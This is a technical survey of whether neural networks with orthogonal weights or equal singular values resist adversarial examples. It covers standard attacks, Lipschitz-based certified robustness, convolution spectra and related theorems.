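# Equal singular values in neural network weights and resistance to adversarial examples

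## Singular values, orthogonal weights and adversarial examples

A neural network that classifies images passes each image through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. These networks are accurate on ordinary photographs, but a change too small for a person to see can often make them misclassify a photograph. Since 2017, several groups have proposed that a network resists such changes better when each of its weight matrices is close to orthogonal, which means roughly that the matrix stretches its inputs by the same factor in every direction. These stretching factors are the matrix's singular values.

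### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define an adversarial example for a correctly classified image $x$ as a valid image $z$ that lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ under a chosen distance measure and that the network assigns to a different class. A claim of robustness therefore means little without both the distance measure and $\varepsilon$.

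Most work measures the change to an image with one of two distances. The $\ell_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two can rank changes differently. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, about 0.031, gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.031 and an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74. Shifting a single value by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 on both measures, which is smaller than the first change by $\ell_2$ but much larger by $\ell_\infty$.

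Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny shifts matter using only linear algebra. Suppose a unit computes the dot product of its input with a weight vector $w$, whose $n$ entries have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves each input value by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the matching weight, raises the unit's output by $\varepsilon m n$. This increase grows with $n$, while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the shift stays at $\varepsilon$, so invisible changes to thousands of input values add up to a large change in the output.

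### Attacks, and what a failed attack proves

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the same reasoning into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $J$ is the loss, the quantity that training drives down. FGSM costs one gradient calculation. In 2014, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it made a network trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images. By later standards it is a weak attack, because it assumes that the loss goes on rising in a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget.

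Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step has carried it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to test networks and also to train them. Their version of adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has perturbed, looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

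$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

PGD handles the inner maximum and ordinary training the outer minimum.

Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under an attack of a stated type and size. The score depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

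Even PGD can miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein attributed this to its fixed step size and usual loss function, and built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network's outputs, up to 5,000 times in the standard setting. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found that 13 had robust accuracy more than 10% below the published figure. AutoAttack has since become the standard test for comparing defences. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard had used it to score more than 120 of them, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

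Including an attack that doesn't use gradients helps detect gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list symptoms of masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For instance, a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, an attack without access to gradients beats one with access, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. One cause they name is gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Singular values are directly related to this cause because they determine how much a layer can shrink or enlarge the gradients that pass back through it.

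The scale of a model's scores can be enough to make a gradient-based attack fail. Croce and Hein studied a published CIFAR-10 model on which PGD failed because almost every entry of the gradient was numerically zero. When they divided all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, the attack began to work. A training method that alters singular values may well alter the scale of the scores too, so a gain under FGSM or PGD alone is weak evidence that the method improves robustness.

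A successful attack shows that the network is vulnerable on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with attacks can therefore only overstate the network's true accuracy against perturbations. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that no perturbation up to a stated size changes a correct answer, and it can only be too low. If a network has 70% robust accuracy and 60% certified accuracy, its true accuracy against perturbations of that size is between 60% and 70%.

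Many such proofs use the margin and the Lipschitz constant. The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If the margin is large and the Lipschitz constant is small, small changes to the input cannot change the predicted class. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, proves a version of this result that needs the constant only in a neighbourhood of the input. This helps because bounds on the constant for a whole network can be very loose.

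### Singular values and orthogonality

For any real matrix $W$ one can find perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and perpendicular output directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, all of length 1, such that

$$W v_i = \sigma_i u_i, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

This is the singular value decomposition, often written $W = U \Sigma V^\top$, and the numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. A square matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$. The list of singular values is called the spectrum of the matrix. A spectrum is equal, or flat, when all its values are the same, in which case the ellipsoid is a sphere.

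The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It is 1 when all the singular values are equal and grows as they become more uneven. If the smallest singular value is zero, the textbook condition number is infinite, but a common convention for low-rank matrices divides by the smallest non-zero value instead.

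A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal when $W^\top W = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. All its singular values are then 1, and it rotates or reflects its input without changing the input's length. Weight matrices are often not square, and "orthogonal" is then used for two cases. A tall matrix, with more outputs than inputs, can have orthonormal columns ($W^\top W = I$), meaning columns of length 1 at right angles to one another. It preserves the length of every input. A wide matrix can have orthonormal rows ($W W^\top = I$). It sends some input directions to zero because it has fewer outputs than inputs, but it preserves the length of every input in the span of its rows.

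Training and gradient-based attacks both send gradients backwards through the layers, and a linear layer multiplies them by $W^\top$. If $W$ has orthonormal rows, this multiplication doesn't change the gradient's length, a property called gradient-norm preservation. A tall matrix with orthonormal columns preserves the length of its input on the forward pass but can lose part of the gradient on the backward pass.

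(A reader who goes to the original literature may trip over the notation. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, ask for orthonormal rows in wide matrices but print the condition as $W^\top W \approx I$. The product they need is $W W^\top$. The slip does no harm to their method, because the squared penalties on the two products differ only by a constant and so have the same gradient.)

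An orthogonal matrix has a flat spectrum and a spectral norm of 1, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one property to the other. Three small matrices separate the two effects. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(a, b)$ multiplies the first coordinate by $a$ and the second by $b$, so its singular values are $a$ and $b$ when both are positive.

| Matrix | Spectral norm | Condition number | Furthest that an input change of length 0.1 can move the output |
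|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| diag(1, 0.1) | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| diag(10, 10) | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The condition number of a matrix does not by itself limit how far a perturbation can move the output, because multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant scales its spectral norm by the size of that constant but leaves its condition number unchanged. For example, diag(10, 10) has equal singular values, yet it magnifies every perturbation tenfold. The condition number of diag(1, 0.1) is ten times that of the identity, but diag(1, 0.1) never moves the output further than the identity does, and in one direction it moves the output only a tenth as far.

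Singular values also measure only how a matrix changes $\ell_2$ length. For $\ell_\infty$ changes to the input and output, Cisse and colleagues show that the matching quantity is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. Orthogonality controls this sum rather poorly, since it can be anything from 1 to $\sqrt{n}$ in an $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix. Experimenters sometimes mix the two norms. For example, Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, base their argument on the $\ell_2$ condition number but test with FGSM, an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

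### A convolution has two spectra

Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers. Each layer applies the same small block of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. This operation is linear, so it has singular values, but one could compute them from either of two matrices.

A convolutional layer can be represented by two different matrices. The first is the reshaped kernel. A $k \times k$ kernel with $m$ input channels and $m$ output channels becomes a matrix with $m$ rows and $k^2 m$ columns. A channel is one grid of values, such as the image's red values or a map of features computed from the image. The second matrix is the full linear operator, which maps the whole input to the whole output. On an $n \times n$ image, it has $mn^2$ rows and $mn^2$ columns. For a $3 \times 3$ kernel with 64 channels on a $32 \times 32$ image, the reshaped kernel has 64 singular values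 and the full operator has 65,536. The full operator's singular values are the relevant ones for robustness because a perturbation of the image passes through the full operator.

The smallest useful example is a one-dimensional kernel with two weights, $[1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2]$, applied to a signal that wraps round at the end. Each output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs divided by $\sqrt2$. As a matrix the kernel is a single row of length $\sqrt{1/2 + 1/2} = 1$. It has one singular value, 1, and passes every test of orthogonality. Now feed the layer a wave of frequency $\theta$. The output is a wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller by the factor

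$$\frac{|1 + e^{i\theta}|}{\sqrt 2} = \sqrt2\,\big|\cos(\theta/2)\big|.$$

These gains are the singular values of the full operator. A constant signal, with $\theta = 0$, comes out $\sqrt2$ times as large. A signal that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, with $\theta = \pi$, comes out as zero. On a signal of length 4 the full spectrum is $\sqrt2, 1, 1, 0$. (The alternating pattern fits only signals of even length. At length 101 the smallest gain is about 0.022 and the condition number about 64, against 1 for the reshaped kernel.)

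Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, proved the general rule for the singular values of convolutions that wrap around at the edges. Taking the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the kernel for each pair of input and output channels gives an $m \times m$ matrix at each of the $n^2$ frequencies. The layer's singular values are the singular values of all these matrices, collected together. This method reduces the computation from the order of $n^6 m^3$ operations to $n^2 m^2 (m + \log n)$. In a standard 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they found spectral norms between 2.5 and 2.8 for the convolutional layers. They warn that the largest singular value of the reshaped kernel is often quite different from that of the full operator.

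Most practical layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so the Fourier rule is only approximate for them. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) gives a way to adjust the wrapped spectrum for zero padding. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) gives a scalable way to compute the entire spectrum, along with the singular vectors if needed.

The early proposals worked with the reshaped kernel. Cisse and colleagues recognized that this differs from the full operator. They showed that for a one-dimensional kernel of width $2k+1$, the operator's spectral norm is at most $\sqrt{2k+1}$ times that of the reshaped kernel, and they divided the layer's output by that factor. This keeps the operator's spectral norm at or below 1, but it cannot make unequal singular values equal. For example, after the two-weight kernel above is divided by $\sqrt2$,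 its gains still range from 1 down to 0. Singh and colleagues also defined the condition number of a convolution from the reshaped kernel, with no correction. The term "orthogonal convolution" can therefore refer to either the reshaped kernel or the full operator, depending on the paper.

### Where the proposal came from

Szegedy and colleagues linked singular values to adversarial examples in the 2013 paper that introduced the term. They bounded a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' spectral norms. If one layer stretches its input at most twofold and the next at most threefold, the two together stretch it at most sixfold, and a ReLU between them does not increase this limit. They remarked that small bounds would guarantee the absence of adversarial examples. A large bound does not show that such examples exist, because it is only an upper limit. The remark concerned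 only the largest singular value of each layer and, as Cisse and colleagues later observed, came without an algorithm or an experiment.

Cisse and colleagues introduced orthogonality in 2017 with Parseval networks, partly for convenience. They wanted a spectral norm of 1 in every layer, but considered it impractical to compute the largest singular value throughout training unless the rows of the matrix stayed orthogonal. They therefore kept the rows orthogonal, which also made the singular values equal. In January 2018, Singh and colleagues focused on equality itself, hypothesising that weight matrices with a large condition number contribute to a network's susceptibility to adversarial examples.

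One claim is that keeping the largest singular values small makes a network robust, and a separate claim is that making the singular values equal does. A more recent claim concerns orthogonalised training updates. Optimisers such as Muon make the singular values of each change to a weight matrix nearly equal but do not constrain the matrix itself. Updates with equal singular values can add up to weights with unequal ones. For example, diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) are both orthogonal, but their sum, diag(2, 0), has singular values 2 and 0.

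## The argument from the largest singular value, and what equality adds

Szegedy and colleagues remarked in 2013 that small spectral norms would rule out adversarial examples. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned this remark into a calculation that works for large networks. For each image, it gives a radius within which no $\ell_2$ perturbation can change the network's predicted class. The radius grows with the margin and shrinks as the product of the layers' largest singular values grows, and no other singular values appear in the formula. The case for equal singular values therefore has to rest on how they affect the margin or on how close the computed radius comes to the true one.

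### From spectral norms to a safe radius

Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and follow the distance between them through the network. A layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$ sends them to $Wx + b$ and $Wx' + b$. The bias cancels in the difference, so

$$\|(Wx+b) - (Wx'+b)\| = \|W(x-x')\| \le \sigma_1(W)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

ReLU cannot increase the distance, because $|\max(a,0)-\max(c,0)| \le |a-c|$ for any two numbers $a$ and $c$. A function with this property is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Applying the two steps to every layer in turn gives

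$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad K = \sigma_1(W_1)\,\sigma_1(W_2)\cdots\sigma_1(W_n),$$

where $F(x)$ is the vector of class scores. The network's Lipschitz constant is thus at most $K$.

To get from scores to answers, let $t$ be the correct class and $i$ any other. The difference $F_t - F_i$ is the dot product of $F$ with a vector that has $1$ in position $t$, $-1$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so a perturbation $\delta$ can change the difference by at most $\sqrt2\,K\|\delta\|$. The margin $M$ is the smallest of these differences, so the answer cannot change as long as

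$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

With a margin of 0.5 and $K = 1$, the safe radius is 0.354. If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 1.1, then $K = 1.1^{10} \approx 2.59$ and the radius drops to 0.136. Ten layers with a norm of 2.5 each, the low end of what Sedghi and colleagues measured in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, would give $K \approx 9{,}500$ and a radius of about 0.00004.

Orthogonal weights alone do not bring $K$ down to 1 in a network with other parts that contribute to it, such as batch normalisation and residual connections. Tsuzuku and colleagues treat batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by a learned factor and a running estimate of its spread, as a diagonal matrix with its own spectral norm. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, as residual networks do, the branches' constants add. A block that adds its input to the output of a 1-Lipschitz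 branch can therefore have a constant of 2, and ten such blocks in a row can have a bound of 1,024.

Any method based on this argument has to raise the ratio of $M$ to $K$, and a small $K$ does not help by itself. Dividing every score by ten, for example, also divides $M$ and $K$ by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues work on this ratio by adding $\sqrt2\,cK$ to the score of every wrong class during training, so that the correct class must win by enough to guarantee a radius of $c$. They point out that setting $c$ too large would lead to a network that ignores its input and always gives the same scores. Such a network is useless, even though its Lipschitz constant is 0 and no perturbation changes its answer.

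### The slack in the product

The product $K$ can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. It is computed as if the direction one layer stretches most always reached the next layer as the direction that layer stretches most. For example, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) each have a spectral norm of 2, so $K = 4$, but applied in sequence they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Equality helps here because a product of square orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so its spectral norm is exactly 1 and the product bound has no slack. Activation functions between the matrices can reintroduce some slack, but there is no mismatch between strong and weak directions, because each matrix scales all directions equally.

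In ordinary networks the slack is large. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that $K$ was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere in a network trained without any constraint. A search can miss the steepest point, so the true ratio may be lower. The steepest slope they found was only 1.13 times the steepest slope near a given image, and the smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack found was 1.82 times the radius computed from that local slope. Multiplied together, these factors make the certified radius roughly an eightieth of the size of that perturbation, and most of the shortfall came from multiplying norms.

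Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, as *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes, so no efficient general method is known or expected. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives an upper bound that is provably tighter than the product and that training can minimise directly. This bound is a single constant for the whole input space, so it can still be conservative around a particular image.

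### What unequal singular values do to the margin

Suppose ten consecutive layers are all diag(1, 0.5), with no activation between them. Together they leave the first coordinate unchanged and multiply the second by $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. If the feature that distinguishes the classes lies on the second coordinate, the margin shrinks by the same factor while $K$ stays at 1, so the certified radius falls about a thousandfold. Ten orthogonal layers would have kept the feature at full size.

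Whether the network is really less robust, or only harder to certify, depends on which coordinates the final layer uses. In the table below, the network has one score, whose sign gives the class, so the certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by $K$, without the factor $\sqrt2$. The final layer either adds both coordinates or uses only the second. The orthogonal network consists of ten identity matrices, for which the true and certified distances are equal.

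| Input | Final layer reads | Ten diag(1, 0.5) layers: true distance to the boundary | Ten diag(1, 0.5) layers: certified distance | Ten orthogonal layers: true and certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | both coordinates | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | the second only | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | both coordinates | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the top row, the loss of robustness is real because the useful feature is almost zero by the time the final layer adds the two coordinates, so an attacker can outweigh it with a tiny change to the first. In the middle row, the final layer does not use the first coordinate, and the network is exactly as robust as its orthogonal counterpart, though the certificate does not reflect this. In the bottom row, the useful feature lies on the strong direction, and the network with uneven layers is more robust than the orthogonal one because its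 layers shrink the coordinate an attacker could otherwise have used almost to zero.

So equality keeps a useful feature from landing on a weak direction, but it also passes useless directions on at full strength. If training reliably put useful features on strong directions, unequal singular values would be an advantage. The argument for equality is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that training cannot do this well enough when the network's spectral norms are capped.

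### Layerwise bounds and what a ReLU network can express

A function can fit the data accurately and still have a low Lipschitz constant. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that if any two examples of opposite classes lie more than $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ classifies all of them correctly, even under any perturbation shorter than $c/2$. Their function puts a cone on each example, with height $1$ or $-1$ according to the class, which slopes to zero at distance $c/2$. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 4.58 in $\ell_2$ distance from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a safe radius of 2.29. The construction in effect memorises the examples, and Huster and colleagues expect it to do badly on new ones.

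Huster and colleagues found that the obstacle lies in the layerwise product. Their example is the absolute value function $|x|$, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the layer that produces $x$ and $-x$ has norm 1 and the layer that adds the two has norm 2, so the product is 2. Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computing $|x|$ has a smaller product. Their proof adds up the sizes of the changes in the slope of the network's output along a straight line through the input space, plus the size of the slope at each far end. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2, from $-1$ to $1$, and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4. A ReLU network with a layerwise product of $k$ can have a total of at most $2k$, so $k$ must be at least 2.

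The gap grows with every bend. By the same count, a zigzag with slopes of $\pm1$ and ten bends needs a product of at least 11, although its true Lipschitz constant is still 1. A ReLU network trained under a penalty on the product must therefore have fewer bends or smaller slopes. Consistent with this, Huster and colleagues found in an experiment on MNIST, with one hidden layer of 500 units, that a penalty on the product at first enlarged the region they could certify. A heavier penalty reduced accuracy on clean images and eventually stopped enlarging the region. Adding layers helped only slightly.

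(Huster and colleagues add that their limit carries over to the $\ell_2$ norm, on the ground that the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its $\ell_\infty$ norm. That isn't so. A single column with entries 1 and 1 has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$ and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1. The conclusion that ReLU networks face a similar limit in $\ell_2$ is nonetheless right, by a different proof.)

### Gradient-norm preservation

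*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives a different proof and also a way round the limit. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no layer can lengthen the gradient as it is propagated back from the score to the input. For the network to have a slope of 1 at some input, as on the side of a steep cone, every layer must therefore preserve the gradient's length there. This is gradient-norm preservation, applied to the whole network and not only to its matrices.

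ReLU breaks the requirement that the gradient keep its full length. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient at each unit by 1 if the unit's input was positive and by 0 if it was negative. Each zero removes part of the gradient, unless the gradient at that unit was already zero. A ReLU network can therefore meet the requirement only where every unit that affects the score is switched on, and there ReLU passes those units' inputs through unchanged. Anil and colleagues proved a general result that also rules out sigmoid and tanh: if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, every activation is 1-Lipschitz, monotonic and acts on one unit at a time, and the gradient of the single score has length 1 almost everywhere, then the network computes a linear function.

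Their replacement, GroupSort, splits a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and it outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. Sorting only reorders the values, so the backward pass moves the gradient's entries back to their original positions and preserves the gradient's length. The function is still nonlinear, because the order depends on the input.

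The absolute value function shows the difference. A matrix with a single column of length 1 sends $x$ to the pair $(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2)$, and MaxMin turns the pair into $(|x|/\sqrt2,\,-|x|/\sqrt2)$. A final row $(1/\sqrt2,\,-1/\sqrt2)$, also of length 1, gives $|x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|$. All the singular values are 1, so the bound given by their product is 1, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant of $|x|$.

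The limit Huster and colleagues described comes from combining a layerwise bound with ReLU, and changing the activation removes it. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely when the layers satisfy an $\ell_\infty$-type norm constraint. They could not extend the proof to layers with a spectral norm of 1, which is the case that matters for singular values, but they found no function on which such networks failed in practice. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) has since proved a comparable result for a class of residual networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole by construction.

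A second theorem, by Anil and colleagues, concerns equal singular values. It covers networks that output one score, have weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1, and have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. In such a network, one can replace each weight matrix with one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function that the network computes. This is possible because a gradient that passes back through $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ keeps its length only if it lies entirely along directions whose singular value is 1. Directions with smaller singular values therefore have no influence on the score, so resetting their singular values to 1 leaves the function unchanged.

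The theorem shows that, under its conditions, using orthogonal matrices doesn't reduce the network's expressive power, but not that it makes the network more robust than another with the same Lipschitz constant. The theorem also requires a slope of exactly 1 at almost every input. A classifier doesn't need this, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that many practical tasks don't call for it.

They therefore tested whether equality helps when the slope is not forced to be 1. They made the singular values equal with a 1971 algorithm by Björck and Bowie, which in its simplest form repeatedly replaces a matrix $A$ by $\tfrac32 A - \tfrac12 AA^\top A$. Each repetition keeps the directions the same and turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $(3\sigma - \sigma^3)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, then 0.999. The rival method, spectral normalisation, divides each matrix by its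 largest singular value. The other singular values can then also rise to 1, but Anil and colleagues found that they rarely do.

The task was to estimate the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two collections of images are. It equals the largest difference in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two collections. Every 1-Lipschitz network therefore gives an estimate that is too low, and a network that uses more of its permitted slope gives a higher one. The networks had three layers of 720 units and compared real images with the output of an image generator.

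| Activation | MNIST, largest value capped | MNIST, all values equal | CIFAR-10, largest value capped | CIFAR-10, all values equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |

This comparison holds the spectral norm fixed and varies only the other singular values. Equal singular values raised the estimate in every row, by between a quarter and three fifths, even for ReLU, which removes part of the benefit. If a classifier can use extra slope to push its classes apart, equal singular values should also give it larger margins at $K = 1$, and hence larger certified radii. The size of this effect in practice has to be judged from the certified accuracies that orthogonal networks have reached.

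The Wasserstein experiment did not measure robustness. Anil and colleagues attacked some of their MNIST networks with FGSM and PGD, but those networks had a cap on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of their weights, so the results don't test the effect of equal singular values. A measurement on MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights and a permitted Lipschitz constant of 10 is more informative. On the training images, the GroupSort network reached a slope close to 10, while the ReLU network stayed nearer 8. When Anil and colleagues tightened the constraint on ReLU networks, more units stayed on for every input, up to about a tenth of them. Those units had become linear, which let the gradient through.

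### The OrthDNN theorem

In *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2019) arrived at equal singular values from a different starting point, the generalisation error. This is the gap between a network's average loss on its training examples and its expected loss on new examples from the same source. They divide the input space into small regions and examine how much the loss can vary within each one. If it varies little, the loss on a training example is a good guide to the loss on other inputs in the same region.

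The variation depends on how much the network stretches or squeezes distances. For a network with $L$ layers and inputs no longer than $b$, Jia and colleagues define

$$\delta = 2b\,\max\!\left(\Big|\prod_{i=1}^{L}\sigma^{i}_{\max}-1\Big|,\ \Big|\prod_{i=1}^{L}\sigma^{i}_{\min}-1\Big|\right),$$

where $\sigma^i_{\max}$ and $\sigma^i_{\min}$ are the largest and the smallest non-zero singular values of layer $i$. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\nu$ over the draw of $m$ training examples, the generalisation error is at most

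$$\max\{A(\gamma+\delta),\ \mathrm{PE}(\delta)\} + M_0\sqrt{\frac{2^{k+1}\log(2)\,C^k}{\gamma^k m}+\frac{2\log(1/\nu)}{m}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the diameter of the regions, $A$ limits how fast the loss changes with the network's output, $M_0$ is the largest possible loss, and $k$ and $C$ describe the dimension and extent of the set the inputs lie on. $\mathrm{PE}(\delta)$ is the largest difference in loss between neighbouring examples when the network may have changed the distance between them by as much as $\delta$ allows. It never decreases as $\delta$ grows.

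For a fixed $\gamma$, then, the bound is best when $\delta = 0$, which requires both products to equal 1. A short lemma shows that every layer must then have equal singular values. Write each $\sigma^i_{\min}$ as $\alpha_i\,\sigma^i_{\max}$, with $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. If both products are 1, the product of the $\alpha_i$ is also 1, and since none of them exceeds 1, they must all equal 1. The common value need not be 1 in each layer, since a layer whose singular values are all 2 can be followed by one whose singular values are all 1/2. But equal singular values don't improve the bound if their overall scale is wrong. Ten layers of diag(1, 0.5) have $\delta \approx 2b$, while ten layers with every singular value at 1.1 do worse, at about $3.2b$.

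This is the only theoretical result here that singles out equal singular values as an optimum, and people could easily read too much into it. The theorem minimises an upper bound with respect to one of its terms, so the actual error may be smallest when the singular values are unequal. Jia and colleagues describe the improvement over earlier bounds as incremental. The region size $\gamma$ also depends on the largest singular values, and they treat it as a trade-off to set separately.

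More importantly for adversarial examples, the generalisation error is an average over inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, and an attacker's inputs don't come from that source. Adversarial examples could lie next to every image and still be so improbable as natural inputs that they have no noticeable effect on the average. The theorem also assumes that the differences between neighbouring inputs avoid the directions that the network sends to zero, but an attacker's perturbation need not avoid them.

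The geometry carries over. Inside a region where the network acts linearly, $\delta = 0$ means that it preserves the distance between inputs, so it neither magnifies nor shrinks a perturbation there. But shrinking can help. In the bottom row of the earlier table with the diag(1, 0.5) layers, shrinking a useless direction made the network more robust, though the OrthDNN bound penalizes that shrinking. Jia and colleagues tested their networks on corruptions common in natural images and reported better robustness, which fits what the theorem is about.

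### Small margins in a network with a perfect spectrum

None of these arguments ensures that the margin is large to begin with. A network with flawless singular values can have a tiny one.

Let every layer be a square orthogonal matrix, leave out the activations, and let the last layer be a row $w$ of length 1 that produces a single score. Then

$$f(x) = w^\top Q_n \cdots Q_1\, x = u^\top x,$$

where $u$ is again a vector of length 1, because orthogonal matrices only rotate or reflect $w$. The shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero is $-(u^\top x)\,u$, and its length is $|u^\top x|$. The certificate gives the same length, so it has no slack here.

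The squared cosines of the angles between $x$ and any $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average $1/d$. If $u$ bears no special relation to $x$, the score $|u^\top x|$ is therefore typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072, and a perturbation of about 1.8% of the image's length is enough to flip the answer. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the image has length 27.7 and the perturbation has length 0.5. Spread over all the pixel values, the perturbation is about 0.009 each, or a little over two steps on the 0–255 scale.

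Training can improve on this by turning $u$ towards a direction in which the classes differ. As $u$ turns, the distance from a given image to the boundary can take any value from zero to $\|x\|$, while every singular value in every layer stays at 1. Robustness in this network therefore depends entirely on directions, which the singular values don't determine.

### Theorems on random networks

A series of theorems shows that, for many architectures, non-linear activations do not protect a network with random directions. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth with independent Gaussian weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any non-zero input $x$ and almost all choices of weights, following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt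 d$, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output.

The matrices in this theorem are close to orthogonal. A Gaussian matrix with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, scaled as in Daniely and Schacham, has singular values between roughly $1-\sqrt{k/d}$ and $1+\sqrt{k/d}$. For a layer that reduces 10,000 values to 100, the range is roughly 0.9 to 1.1. The theorem requires $k/d$ to tend to zero at every layer as the network grows, so the singular values all approach 1, yet the network still has adversarial examples.

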